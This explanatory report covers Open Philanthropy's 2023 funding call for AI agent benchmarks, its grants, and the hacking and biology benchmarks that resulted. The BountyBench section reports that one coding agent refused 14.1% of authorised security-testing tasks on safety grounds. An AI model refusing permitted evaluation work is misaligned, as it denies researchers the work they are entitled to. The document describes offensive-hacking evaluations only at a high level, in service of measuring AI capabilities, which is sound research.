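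It is also uncertain whether gentler scoring makes progress smooth. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that sudden jumps in model abilities may be a mirage produced by all-or-nothing metrics. When they scored arithmetic by counting the wrong pieces of each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, the jumps disappeared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this measure is too forgiving. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

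Other jumps remained when the metric changed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found jumps on three text-generation tasks under every available metric, including several that gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU. That probability also began to rise only after the models' general error at predicting text had fallen below a threshold. In the toy example, partial credit removes the part of a jump that comes from multiplying the steps together, but the partial score still jumps if $p$ itself does.

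### What the funder would not pay for

Open Philanthropy excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, though a team could improve an agent's design while working out its baseline results. The funder gave no reason for this rule. A likely one is that it already worried that benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and paying for better agents would do so more directly.

The call also excluded question-and-answer tests like MMLU, since its purpose was to find out what agents could do. This rule was more about the test conditions than the questions, so a new set of mathematics problems could qualify if the builders used it to test an agent with tools, such as one for running code.

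Tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests were also ineligible, including tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its training). The funder wanted to know how competently an agent works when it doesn't refuse. Some researchers had objected that agents' vulnerability to manipulation was limiting their commercial use, so any measure of real-world ability should include it. The funder found this plausible and welcomed tasks that require robustness to manipulation, such as making money by trading cryptocurrency online, but not tests of robustness alone.

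The call also excluded tests of models' values, ethics or fairness, and projects to apply LLMs to good causes, such as tools for doctors or better translation for less common languages. The written call did not state these exclusions, or the one on refusals, until 28 April 2024, more than five months after it opened. The slides from November 2023 had covered some of them by listing tests of jailbreaks and misalignment as out of scope.

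### What applicants could give up

Benchmark builders usually want a test that is cheap to run, objective to grade, exactly reproducible and large. Open Philanthropy liked these properties too, but expected them to conflict with the three Cs and told applicants to sacrifice them if necessary. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. People could grade the results, because some kinds of success are a matter of judgement. For example, whether an agent does better than a call-centre worker depends on what customers prefer. The same agent could get different results on different days, which is unavoidable when a task involves other people. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, since hundreds of highly consequential ones would be hard to devise and run.

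To reduce some of these costs, the funder referred applicants to METR's task standard, a common format that lets research groups share tasks. The UK's AI Safety Institute was already using the standard.

The concession on numbers is probably the most expensive one. If the tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, and an agent succeeds on half of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

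where $n$ is the number of tasks. With WebArena's 812 tasks, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. With twenty tasks, the margin is about 22 points. A real improvement from 40% to 55% could easily get lost in that noise, which makes it harder to see the gradual rise that the funder hoped for.

Human grading also lets whichever side dislikes a score dismiss it easily, which is a problem for benchmarks meant to bring together people who disagreed. But the alternative was more tests like WebArena, with objective scores on errands that neither side cared much about. Testing important tasks seems better, even if people argue about the grading.

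### The companion call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on the real-world impacts of LLM systems, which Cotra announced on the same day, covered nearly everything except agent benchmarks. Its first example was randomised trials. In one trial from 2022, programmers using GitHub's coding assistant Copilot wrote a simple web server in about one hour, while those without it took about two. In another, consultants with access to GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, but some worse. These effects depend on how people use the tool, so a benchmark that tests agents by themselves can't detect them.

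The funder also suggested polling random samples of people on how they used LLMs, interviewing companies that were putting agents to work, and collecting thousands of real cases from sources such as Reddit. It proposed gathering economic indicators in one place, including revenue from LLM products and real interest rates, which might reflect what investors expect from AI. It also suggested building games in which the public guesses what a model can do and then finds out.

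The 2023 call expressed particular interest in conditional forecasts, in which experts predict what would happen in the world if models reached a certain benchmark score. These forecasts would have supplemented the benchmarks, because a score alone doesn't show how much impact to expect. A conditional forecast is at least an explicit guess that people can later check.

The companion call closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of what the benchmark call paid out. Part of the money went to an expert panel that forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this call had drawn much less interest than the benchmark call, even though, she said, everyone agrees that benchmarks consistently overestimate real-world performance because their tasks are clean and self-contained. Academics were already keen to move into agent benchmarks,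 whereas good ways to measure AI's effects outside benchmarks are harder to think of.

That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone with a suitable idea to apply to the benchmark call instead of the companion call. It warned that proposals to the companion call were more likely to fail and might take longer to assess. It also closed that call almost three months before the benchmark call, to focus on other priorities.

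## Who received the money?

Most of the $25 million went to university laboratories, and the most common subject was hacking. Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures, published short records of the grants. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, for example, gives the amount, the month and the professor in charge. The details below for one other Stanford grant come from *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects information on AI risk. A dash marks a lead or date missing from the record.

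| Recipient | Lead | What the benchmark tests | Sum | Awarded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | – | Biology research | $2,946,250 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Percy Liang | Hacking | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | Hacking | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Maryland | Yizheng Chen | Hacking | $1,721,079 | about September 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
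| Center for Open Science | Brian Nosek, Tim Errington | Evaluating, replicating and doing research | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | – | AI research | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton | Karthik Narasimhan | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | – | Longterm Wiki |
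| Princeton | Arvind Narayanan | AI research | $863,143 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Jena | Kevin Jablonka | Working out chemical structures | $828,979 | October 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Illinois | Daniel Kang | Hacking | $800,000 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | Machine-learning research | $756,396 | – | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley | Koushik Sen | Software engineering | $739,866 | – | Open Philanthropy |
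| Oxford | Jakob Foerster | Replicating computational research | $622,167 | about September 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| FutureSearch | – | Forecasting geopolitical events | $606,600 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Graham Neubig | Web-based office work | $547,452 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | Data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
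| Straumli | Paul Bricman | Hacking | $400,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | Matthew Kenney | AI research | $397,350 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Daniel Kang | Hacking | $265,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| ETH Zürich | Florian Tramèr | Attacks on published defences | $130,000 | September 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory | Forecasting | $100,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
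| Minnesota | Dongyeop Kang | Legal work | $74,132 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Harmony Intelligence | – | Making money | $54,270 | June 2024 | Good Ventures |

The dates for Maryland and Oxford are estimates, based on their position near ETH Zürich in Open Philanthropy's list of grants.

### How much is missing?

These 24 grants total $22,062,847, leaving about $2.9 million of the stated $25 million unaccounted for. That is enough for another grant the size of Liang's, so the shares below could change somewhat.

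The gap may also be larger. The funder gave the $25 million figure when it closed the call in July 2024, but at least four of the awards are dated later. If the figure excludes those four, more than $5 million is missing. But the funder changed the amount of Harmony Intelligence's grant in June 2025, and if the original amount was larger, that would explain part of the gap.

The late awards came from the agent benchmarks call. Open Philanthropy's *Friedrich Schiller University Jena — Analytical Chemistry Benchmark* attributes the October 2024 chemistry grant to that call, and Good Ventures says the same of Daniel Kang's April 2025 grant. Two similar grants came from other programmes. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* attributes $3,390,000 for a hacking benchmark at UC Berkeley to the call on improving evaluations. Good Ventures attributes the other grant, $680,000 to Kang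 for research on benchmarks in general, to a call on AI governance.

At least one project may have started before the call was public. Kenney founded the Algorithmic Research Group, and Kenney's own grant has the same stated purpose as the group's. According to Open Philanthropy, the group's grant followed support from September 2023, two months before the call. If that earlier support was Kenney's grant, the funder had already paid for a pilot of the work it later requested.

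### Hacking and research came first

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other attacks | 7 | $8,330,429 | 37.8% |
| Biology, chemistry and research in general | 4 | $6,097,396 | 27.6% |
| AI and machine-learning research | 5 | $3,949,389 | 17.9% |
| Software, data, office and legal work, and making money | 6 | $2,979,033 | 13.5% |
| Forecasting | 2 | $706,600 | 3.2% |

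Of the three large-scale effects the call asked about, faster research and development received the most money, about $10.0 million across AI research and the other sciences. Hacking came second and was the only destructive ability with its own grants. FutureHouse's biology benchmark might also provide some evidence about weapons, but its stated subject is ordinary research and development.

Surprisingly little money went to benchmarks for the professions. Most of the $3.0 million in the fourth row went to software engineering and data science, which are close to benchmark builders' own work. Only the Carnegie Mellon and Minnesota grants name other occupations (managers, accountants and legal work). Together they come to $621,584, less than 3% of the known total, and Carnegie Mellon's grant also covers software engineers. Few of these benchmarks would have helped a policymaker judge whether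 agents would soon replace large numbers of office workers.

Making money did even worse. Harmony Intelligence's benchmark, which covers the same ability as Suleyman's million-dollar test, has the smallest grant in the table.

These totals depend on who applied as well as on the funder's priorities. The list of winners doesn't reveal whether Open Philanthropy turned down good proposals on accountancy or never received any. Practicality probably mattered too. Researchers can run a hacking task on a simulated network and have a program check whether the agent got in, but a realistic test of management needs people for the agent to manage. Coefficient Giving later noted that the 2023 call had not focused solely on abilities relevant to global catastrophes, which helps explain why the list includes legal work and chemistry.

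Still, the six separate grants for hacking benchmarks seem deliberate. If one benchmark fails or saturates early, another team's may remain useful, and underestimating how well models can hack would be harmful. The six grants left less money for subjects with only one team or none.

### Universities, nonprofits and small organisations

Thirteen universities received 15 of the grants, worth $14,540,877, or 65.9% of the known total. Three nonprofits received $4,746,250 (21.5%), nearly all of it for FutureHouse and the Center for Open Science. Another $2,113,370 (9.6%) went to four small organisations, some of them companies: the Algorithmic Research Group, FutureSearch, Straumli and Harmony Intelligence. The two grants to individuals, Kenney and Kang, totalled $662,350 (3.0%).

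The university share is probably an underestimate. The Center for Open Science is sharing its project with Pennsylvania State University, Notre Dame and Old Dominion University (Wu 2024, in *Benchmark*). Kang, who received a personal grant, is also a professor, and the grant continued work that the funder had first paid for through the University of Illinois. However, New York University has an outside partner, New Foundry, so its part of the university share may be too high.

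None of the known recipients is a leading AI developer, although the call was open to companies. This affects how much people trust the results, because developers have an interest in how their own models score. Some recipients are still involved in AI development, however. Open Philanthropy describes FutureHouse's mission as building semi-autonomous AIs that can do scientific research, and critics later complained that some of the funded professors also build agents.

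The money was quite concentrated, with the five largest grants making up 52% of the known total. The median grant was about $748,000. The call's stated range was $300,000 to $3 million. The two largest grants came within $65,000 of the maximum and five fell below the minimum, so the funder evidently treated the range as a guide.

At least eight of the grants run for two years, the longest period envisaged in the call. Academic teams need time to hire students and build tasks, but a two-year schedule makes it harder to meet the aim of having tests ready before models could pass them. The Center for Open Science's two-year grant dates from July 2024, so it was meant to last until about mid-2026. A team on that schedule has to design tasks for models two or three generations newer than the ones it can try them on.

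### METR and the people who advised on the call

METR is not among the known recipients, probably because Cotra's marriage to Christiano created a conflict of interest. Funders commonly bar staff from deciding on grants to organisations with which a close relative has ties. Someone else can sometimes make the decision instead, but that is harder when the person with the conflict runs the whole programme. The simplest solution is then to exclude the organisation from the competition.

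Excluding METR would have been a real loss, because few groups had more experience building this kind of test. METR would still have had a good deal of influence, partly through its task standard and partly because Christiano and Beth Barnes, METR's head, commented on a draft of the call.

They were two of 13 outsiders whom Open Philanthropy thanked for feedback on that draft. Three of the others, Liang, Hashimoto and Tramèr, later led funded projects worth $3,947,000 in total, about 18% of the money in the table. A fourth, Ezra Karger, works at the Forecasting Research Institute, which received $100,000. Nothing suggests that advice on the draft earned anyone a grant, and a funder that consults the best people on benchmarks will naturally include some who could build them. But these advisers saw the criteria early and had a chance to shape them, advantages that applicants outside this group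 lacked.

### Did evaluations crowd out other safety research?

In an October 2024 analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Thomas Barnes estimated that Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarking. The rest went to work such as interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and robustness. Excluding evaluations, technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. Barnes concluded that very few grants went directly towards making systems aligned, controllable or safely built.

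Barnes spent a few hours downloading the funder's public list of grants, filtering it by focus area and sorting the technical grants by approach. The sorting involved judgement, because a project on measuring robustness could reasonably go under either heading. The count also stops before the end of 2024. It assigns each grant to the year it was awarded, so a large three-year grant made in 2022 raises the total for 2022 and adds nothing to the next two years, even if the laboratory spends the same amount every year.

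This one call probably accounts for most of the 68%. That share implies about $19 million for evaluations, and the grants in the table with firm dates between January and September 2024 total $10.9 million. The undated grants could make up the rest. Barnes was therefore looking at an unusual year for the funder, when a single large programme was paying out.

The call can't explain the whole decline in other work. If the remaining 32%, about $9 million, was what remained after an 80% fall, the 2022 figure must have been around $45 million, or $36 million more. Even if all the evaluation money had gone to other technical research instead, the total would have been $28 million, well short of the 2022 level. Either something else had changed, or the 2022 figure included some very large multi-year grants.

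Later figures are less clear. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's 2024 spending on AI safety at about $50 million and also attributes 68% of it to evaluations. It appears to apply Barnes's percentage to the wrong total, since Barnes's $19 million would be 38% of $50 million. Any further evaluation grants late in the year would raise that share, and the two totals may not cover the same kinds of work.

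The funder put more money into other technical research soon afterwards. Its $40 million call for safety research in 2025 was nearly as large as all the non-evaluation funding that Barnes's figures imply for 2022.

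## What tests of hacking and biology did the grants produce?

The first benchmarks from the 2023 call were LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that FutureHouse released in July 2024, and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that a Stanford team released a month later. Coefficient Giving lists both as products of the call. Three more hacking benchmarks followed between March and May 2025: CVE-Bench from the University of Illinois, AutoAdvExBench from ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind, and BountyBench from Stanford.

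These three benchmarks are less directly linked to the call, because researchers often thank a funder without naming the programme. CVE-Bench and BountyBench acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy and come from the groups of Daniel Kang and Percy Liang, who both held hacking grants under the call. AutoAdvExBench names no funder, but it matches Open Philanthropy's description of its ETH Zürich grant, and Florian Tramèr, who leads the ETH Zürich project, is a co-author.

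Judging by the dates, some of the work seems to have begun before the grants were awarded. Stanford received its award only a month before Cybench appeared, so the grant probably paid more for extending Cybench than for starting it. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates FutureHouse's award to March 2024, four months before LAB-Bench appeared.

### Cybench

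Security specialists practise and compete in capture-the-flag contests. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or cipher, and teams score by retrieving it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 of these challenges, taken from four professional-level competitions. They cover cryptography, websites, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. Some resemble puzzles, while others simulate professional work quite accurately.

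The agent works on a simulated Linux machine with standard security tools. It gets a short description of the goal and some starting files, and in many tasks it can also reach a second simulated machine, which runs the program it has to break into. The agent scores one point if it submits the right string, or if the string appears in the output of one of its commands, and zero otherwise. Many published challenges no longer run or can't be solved, so the team wrote a working solution for every task and set up automatic checks that the solution still works. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes it less likely that the models had read the solutions.

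Most results in 2024 would have been zeros with all-or-nothing scoring, so the team divided the tasks into subtasks, each with its own question and answer. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. Four questions come before the flag, starting with which file contains the account details. In one run, GPT-4o got the second question wrong and everything else right, including the flag. It scored 1 for finding the flag with guidance and 4/5 for the subtasks.

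Zhang and colleagues report both of these measures, averaged over all tasks, alongside the share of tasks that each model solved unguided:

| Model | Unguided | Flag found with guidance | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
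| Mixtral 8x22b | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the best model solved seven and the worst solved two. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the top score would be about 12 points, and the unguided ranking would mean very little. The subtask scores separate three models that tied at 7.5%, as the funder hoped partial credit would. They also put o1-preview first, although it solved only four whole tasks. It was evidently good at answering questions about a system but worse at turning the answers into a finished attack.

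Three models found fewer flags with guidance than without it. Each difference was a single task, so it may be due to chance. Guided agents also had only five steps per question, while unguided agents had fifteen for the whole task.

These conditions were fairly restrictive. Each model had one attempt, and the scaffold kept only the model's last three steps in memory. When the team allowed three attempts, GPT-4o's unguided score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. Giving the scaffold a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10.0%, perhaps because the extra options complicated the work. The first scores are therefore better read as a lower bound on what these models could do, and they would have been weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability.

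### Human solving time as a scale of difficulty

Zhang and colleagues measured each challenge's difficulty by its "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Competition organisers usually assign points instead, which they decide beforehand by judgement. First solve times are based on what people actually did and are in units a policymaker can understand. They range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

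In the first tests, first solve time predicted the agents' results well. At least one model, working unguided, solved 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, and no model solved a slower one. The slowest task took people 136 times as long as the agents' limit, but the agents were further along on a logarithmic scale than that ratio suggests. About 9.5 doublings separate the quickest task from the slowest, and the agents had already covered about 2.5 of them. If the limit kept doubling at a steady rate, they were about a quarter of the way to the slowest task.

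The scale is easy to misread, though. A first solve time of 11 minutes doesn't mean that a typical professional needs 11 minutes. It is the best time among all the teams that entered, and it depends on how many did. As a toy model, suppose that each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, and that $n$ teams start together. The expected first solve time is then

$$E[\min(T_1, \dots, T_n)] = \frac{\mu}{n}.$$

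A task that takes the average team ten hours would have a first solve time of one hour in a contest with ten teams and six minutes in a contest with a hundred. Real solving times probably vary less than this calculation assumes, which would make the effect smaller, but the same challenge should still look easier in a more popular competition. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-4o, with guidance, solved a task that had taken people 52 minutes. That task came from a different competition than the 11-minute tasks, and they found the times hard to compare directly.

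First solve times can also overstate difficulty. If the clock starts when a contest opens, an easy challenge that every strong team leaves until the second day gets a long solve time. Coefficient Giving later wrote that the hardest tasks in Cybench take humans "days", but the longest first solve time is barely one day, and it may not represent a day of continuous work.

Tasks that take people a long time are also not necessarily hard for a model. People might need an hour to read through a large program that a model can read in seconds. The slow tasks in Cybench mostly seem to require insight rather than patience. The slowest one needs several separate ideas about cryptography, and no model solved it even when the subtasks pointed to the right technique. This helps explain why the scale worked so well in 2024, but the scale might work less well on tasks that are slow for people because they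 are tedious.

### Real software instead of contests

Kang's group thought capture-the-flag contests were too abstract. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses known software flaws from a US government database, each of which has a CVE number (for "common vulnerabilities and exposures"). The researchers chose 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, including online shops, mail servers and tools for running AI models. All 40 became public in May or June 2024 and are rated critical, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Setting up each application and reproducing its flaw took the researchers 5 to 24 hours.

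The agent gets the address of a working copy of the application and a list of eight goals, such as reading protected files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. It succeeds if it achieves any of them, and a grading program checks the result. In the "one-day" setting, the agent also gets the vulnerability database's short description of the flaw, as an attacker would just after a flaw becomes public. In the "zero-day" setting, it has to find a weakness without help.

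Zhu and colleagues tested three scaffolds, all with GPT-4o, and allowed up to five attempts per task. Their published scores are inconsistent. The results section gives a best score of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but the introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists the original best scores as 10.0% and 12.5%. By any of these figures, the best agent failed at least three-quarters of the tasks.

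The scaffold that Stanford had designed for Cybench succeeded on only 2.5% of the tasks here in the one-day setting, according to the paper's introduction. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low score to the scaffold's design, which suits contests with a clear target better than applications that an agent has to explore. A scaffold that directed a team of specialised agents and gave them an existing security-testing tool did considerably better with the same model.

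A third scaffold, AutoGPT, had a higher success rate without the description of the flaw than with it. According to the logs, when AutoGPT searched on its own, it sometimes found a different, easier flaw in the same application. The rules count this as a success, and the easier flaw would serve a real attacker just as well, but a high score therefore doesn't show that an agent can exploit the 40 critical vulnerabilities. The scoring also can't recognise an attack outside the eight goals. *CyberEvolver* reports that a later audit found problems with the original evaluation design, which led to corrections in version 2.0.

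Liang's group dealt with some of these problems in its second benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Many companies pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting flaws in their software. The benchmark contains 40 flaws, in 25 real software systems, that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw is the basis for three tasks. In "Detect", the agent must find a flaw in the system and write a program that demonstrates it. In "Exploit", it gets the full report on a particular flaw and must demonstrate it. In "Patch", it must repair the flaw without breaking the rest of the software.

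For Detect, the demonstration has to work on the current version of the system and fail on a version where the researchers have fixed a known flaw. The graders can therefore tell which flaw the agent found, which CVE-Bench's graders could not. An attack also counts if it visibly damages the system, for example by making the server unavailable. The drawback is that an agent scores nothing for finding a real but unreported flaw unless its attack causes such damage.

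Each agent had up to three attempts per task. The first three rows of the table show commercial coding products (Claude Code ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the other five show models in a simple scaffold based on Cybench's. The sums in brackets are the bounties attached to the completed tasks.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
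| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90.0% ($14,152) |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90.0% ($14,422) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60.0% ($11,285) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% ($4,420) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% ($1,080) | 40.0% | 45.0% ($3,832) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% ($125) | 37.5% | 50.0% ($4,318) |
| o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% ($3,216) |

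Agents were much better at dealing with a flaw described to them than at finding one. Their results also depended heavily on the scaffold. When run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws, compared with 35% in the simple scaffold. The coding products were better at repairing software than at attacking it, though part of the difference may come from refusals. Codex CLI with o3 declined to continue 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, so its attack scores probably understate what the model could do.

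The dollar values roughly indicate what the work is worth, and they show differences that success rates don't. Three agents each scored 5.0% on Detect, but the total value of the flaws they found ranged from $1,025 to $2,400. No agent's total came near the largest bounty, $30,485, so none can have earned it. Zhang and colleagues also report that agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks, but this figure adds up the results of all eight agents and so counts many repairs several times. The best single agent completed $14,422 worth.

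It is less clear what New York University's hacking grant produced. The NYU CTF Bench dataset is separate from the grant. It has different authors, takes its challenges from a contest organised by the university's students, and already existed when the Stanford team compared Cybench with it in 2024.

### AutoAdvExBench

AutoAdvExBench is about attacks on AI systems. An image classifier is a model that identifies what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier would label correctly, altered by changes below a fixed size that are chosen to make it give a wrong label. Researchers have published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have shown that more than thirty of the peer-reviewed ones don't work.

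*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can do this second group's job. The researchers narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, then tried to run the code. Most of it failed even after several hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software. They got 51 implementations working and added 24 from a self-study course that teaches the subject with clean, simplified code. Open Philanthropy thanked Nicholas Carlini, the first author, among others, for discussions that shaped the call.

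For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that stay within a set limit on changes. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower score means a more successful attack. If the agent returns the pictures unchanged, average accuracy is 85.8%. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

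General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built a scaffold that splits the job into four stages. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but only 6 of the 51 real defences. (The paper gives this rate as 13%, and one of its captions gives the count as 9.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more real defences (11). These samples are too small to show much about which model is better, but the gap between exercises and real defences is far too large to be chance.

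This result raises doubts about Cybench scores, because contest challenges are a kind of exercise. Their designers put in a weakness for someone to find and leave out most of the irrelevant code that would surround it in practice. If the same gap exists in ordinary hacking, a contest score could greatly overstate what an agent can do to real systems. Carlini and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, though they call benchmarks like Cybench exceptionally valuable. Low contest scores are still useful for ruling out an ability.

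But old software may explain part of the gap. Sixteen of the real defences use the first version of the TensorFlow software library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 11 out of 35, or 31%. Old software belongs in the test because it is part of the real world. However, better tools or slightly more capable models could quickly remove this obstacle, and the score might then jump without the agents understanding attacks any better.

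### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to measure progress towards its goal of automating research. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) describes 2,457 questions in eight categories. Three test whether a model can find information in research papers, databases, and the supplementary files that accompany papers. Two test whether it can interpret scientific figures and tables. The others cover working with DNA and protein sequences, laboratory protocols, and cloning, which here means assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in cells.

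The 41 cloning questions are the most demanding. Each has several steps, and Rodriques expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes to answer one. A useful scientific assistant would need to match people on the other categories, but that alone would not make it useful. Rodriques argued that high accuracy on the cloning questions would probably show that a system was useful to molecular biologists.

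In the first tests, human biologists beat every model in nearly every category, mostly by a wide margin. The only exception was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more precise than the humans on tables. Precision is the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, so a model can raise it by skipping hard questions. On figures, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance.

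This comparison favored the humans, who could use any tool except an AI chatbot, while the models had no tools, even for questions about what a database contains. FutureHouse expected that models with suitable tools would do far better, and might match or beat people in some categories. On the cloning questions, however, the bias favored the models. These questions took so much work that the human participants often didn't think them worth answering. Rodriques warned that the human score might be unreasonably low for trained specialists, so a model that later beat it would not necessarily have outperformed a biologist who was trying.

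All of LAB-Bench's questions are multiple-choice, although the call excluded question-and-answer tests unless the project ran them on an agent. LAB-Bench fits this exception only partly. Its full name is the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, and many of its questions are very hard to answer without looking something up. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) calls it the first "agentic" benchmark for research tasks. But its first published results came from models without tools, a kind of test the call excluded.

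In its description of the grant, Open Philanthropy gives no reason for accepting a multiple-choice format. FutureHouse chose the format because it didn't trust models to grade free-form answers in most of the categories. The call allowed human graders, but grading 2,457 answers by hand for every new model would have been a lot of work.

Some models did better than chance on the multiple-choice cloning questions by eliminating unlikely answers and guessing, without knowing how to work out any of the questions. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe multiple choice as a concession to easier grading and acknowledge that some of the original tasks were unrealistic, such as handing the model the relevant figure when a scientist would have to find it in a paper. Their successor benchmark mostly requires written answers and often makes the model find its own sources. Models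 scored between 26 and 46 points lower on it than on comparable parts of LAB-Bench. Most of the questions are new, so the change in format can't account for the whole drop, but LAB-Bench clearly made models look more useful than they were.

### Data analysis and chemistry

FutureHouse announced a second benchmark, BixBench, in March 2025. It tests agents on bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyze biological data. The grant covered two years from March 2024, so it may have paid for BixBench too. FutureHouse argued that existing tests, including its own LAB-Bench, covered specific, constrained tasks and missed how open-ended research is. The funder had made a very similar complaint about benchmarks in 2023.

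In a later version, *BixBench3*, the agent gets the raw data behind a published biology paper, a research goal and some guidance on methods, and has to carry out the whole computational study. The benchmark has 20 studies with 138 graded outputs. The two-year grant had probably ended by the time *BixBench3* appeared in August 2026.

The call's chemistry project, at the University of Jena, will test whether agents can solve problems in organic structural analysis, according to Open Philanthropy. This means working out how the atoms in a carbon-based molecule fit together, which chemists do routinely to identify what they have made. Each problem has a definite answer, so the task suits automatic grading. No paper from the grant seems to have appeared yet. Kevin Jablonka, who leads the project, had already helped to build ChemBench, a broader chemistry test. FutureHouse considers both ChemBench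 and LAB-Bench too constrained.

### How well did they meet the three Cs?

The call asked for construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. None of the five main benchmarks does well on all three.

| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Indication of the hardest tasks | Credit between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking contests | Nearly 25 hours for the fastest team | Subtasks |
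| CVE-Bench | Known flaws in web applications | Critical severity | None |
| BountyBench | Flaws that earned a bounty | A bounty of $30,485 | None, but tasks have dollar values |
| AutoAdvExBench | Published defences and course exercises | Defences from research papers | Classifier accuracy |
| LAB-Bench | Questions about steps in research | At least 10 minutes for a trained biologist | None |

AutoAdvExBench has the strongest claim to construct validity because its tasks are the actual work of a small group of researchers. An agent that did them better than people would be producing new research, so the meaning of its score would be clear. But experts don't consider breaking a single defence publishable, and papers in the field typically break eight or more at once. The work is also rather specialised, and few policymakers would change their minds about AI because an agent had fooled an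 image classifier.

CVE-Bench and BountyBench use software that people outside research depend on, and the damage from a successful attack is easy to imagine. Their weakness is that they are small, with 40 flaws each. Adding one flaw to BountyBench can take tens of hours, which helps explain the size. Neither benchmark has a direct comparison with human performance. CVE-Bench's builders spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, but that includes installing the software, and BountyBench's bounties reflect how much a company cares about a flaw as well as how hard it was to find.

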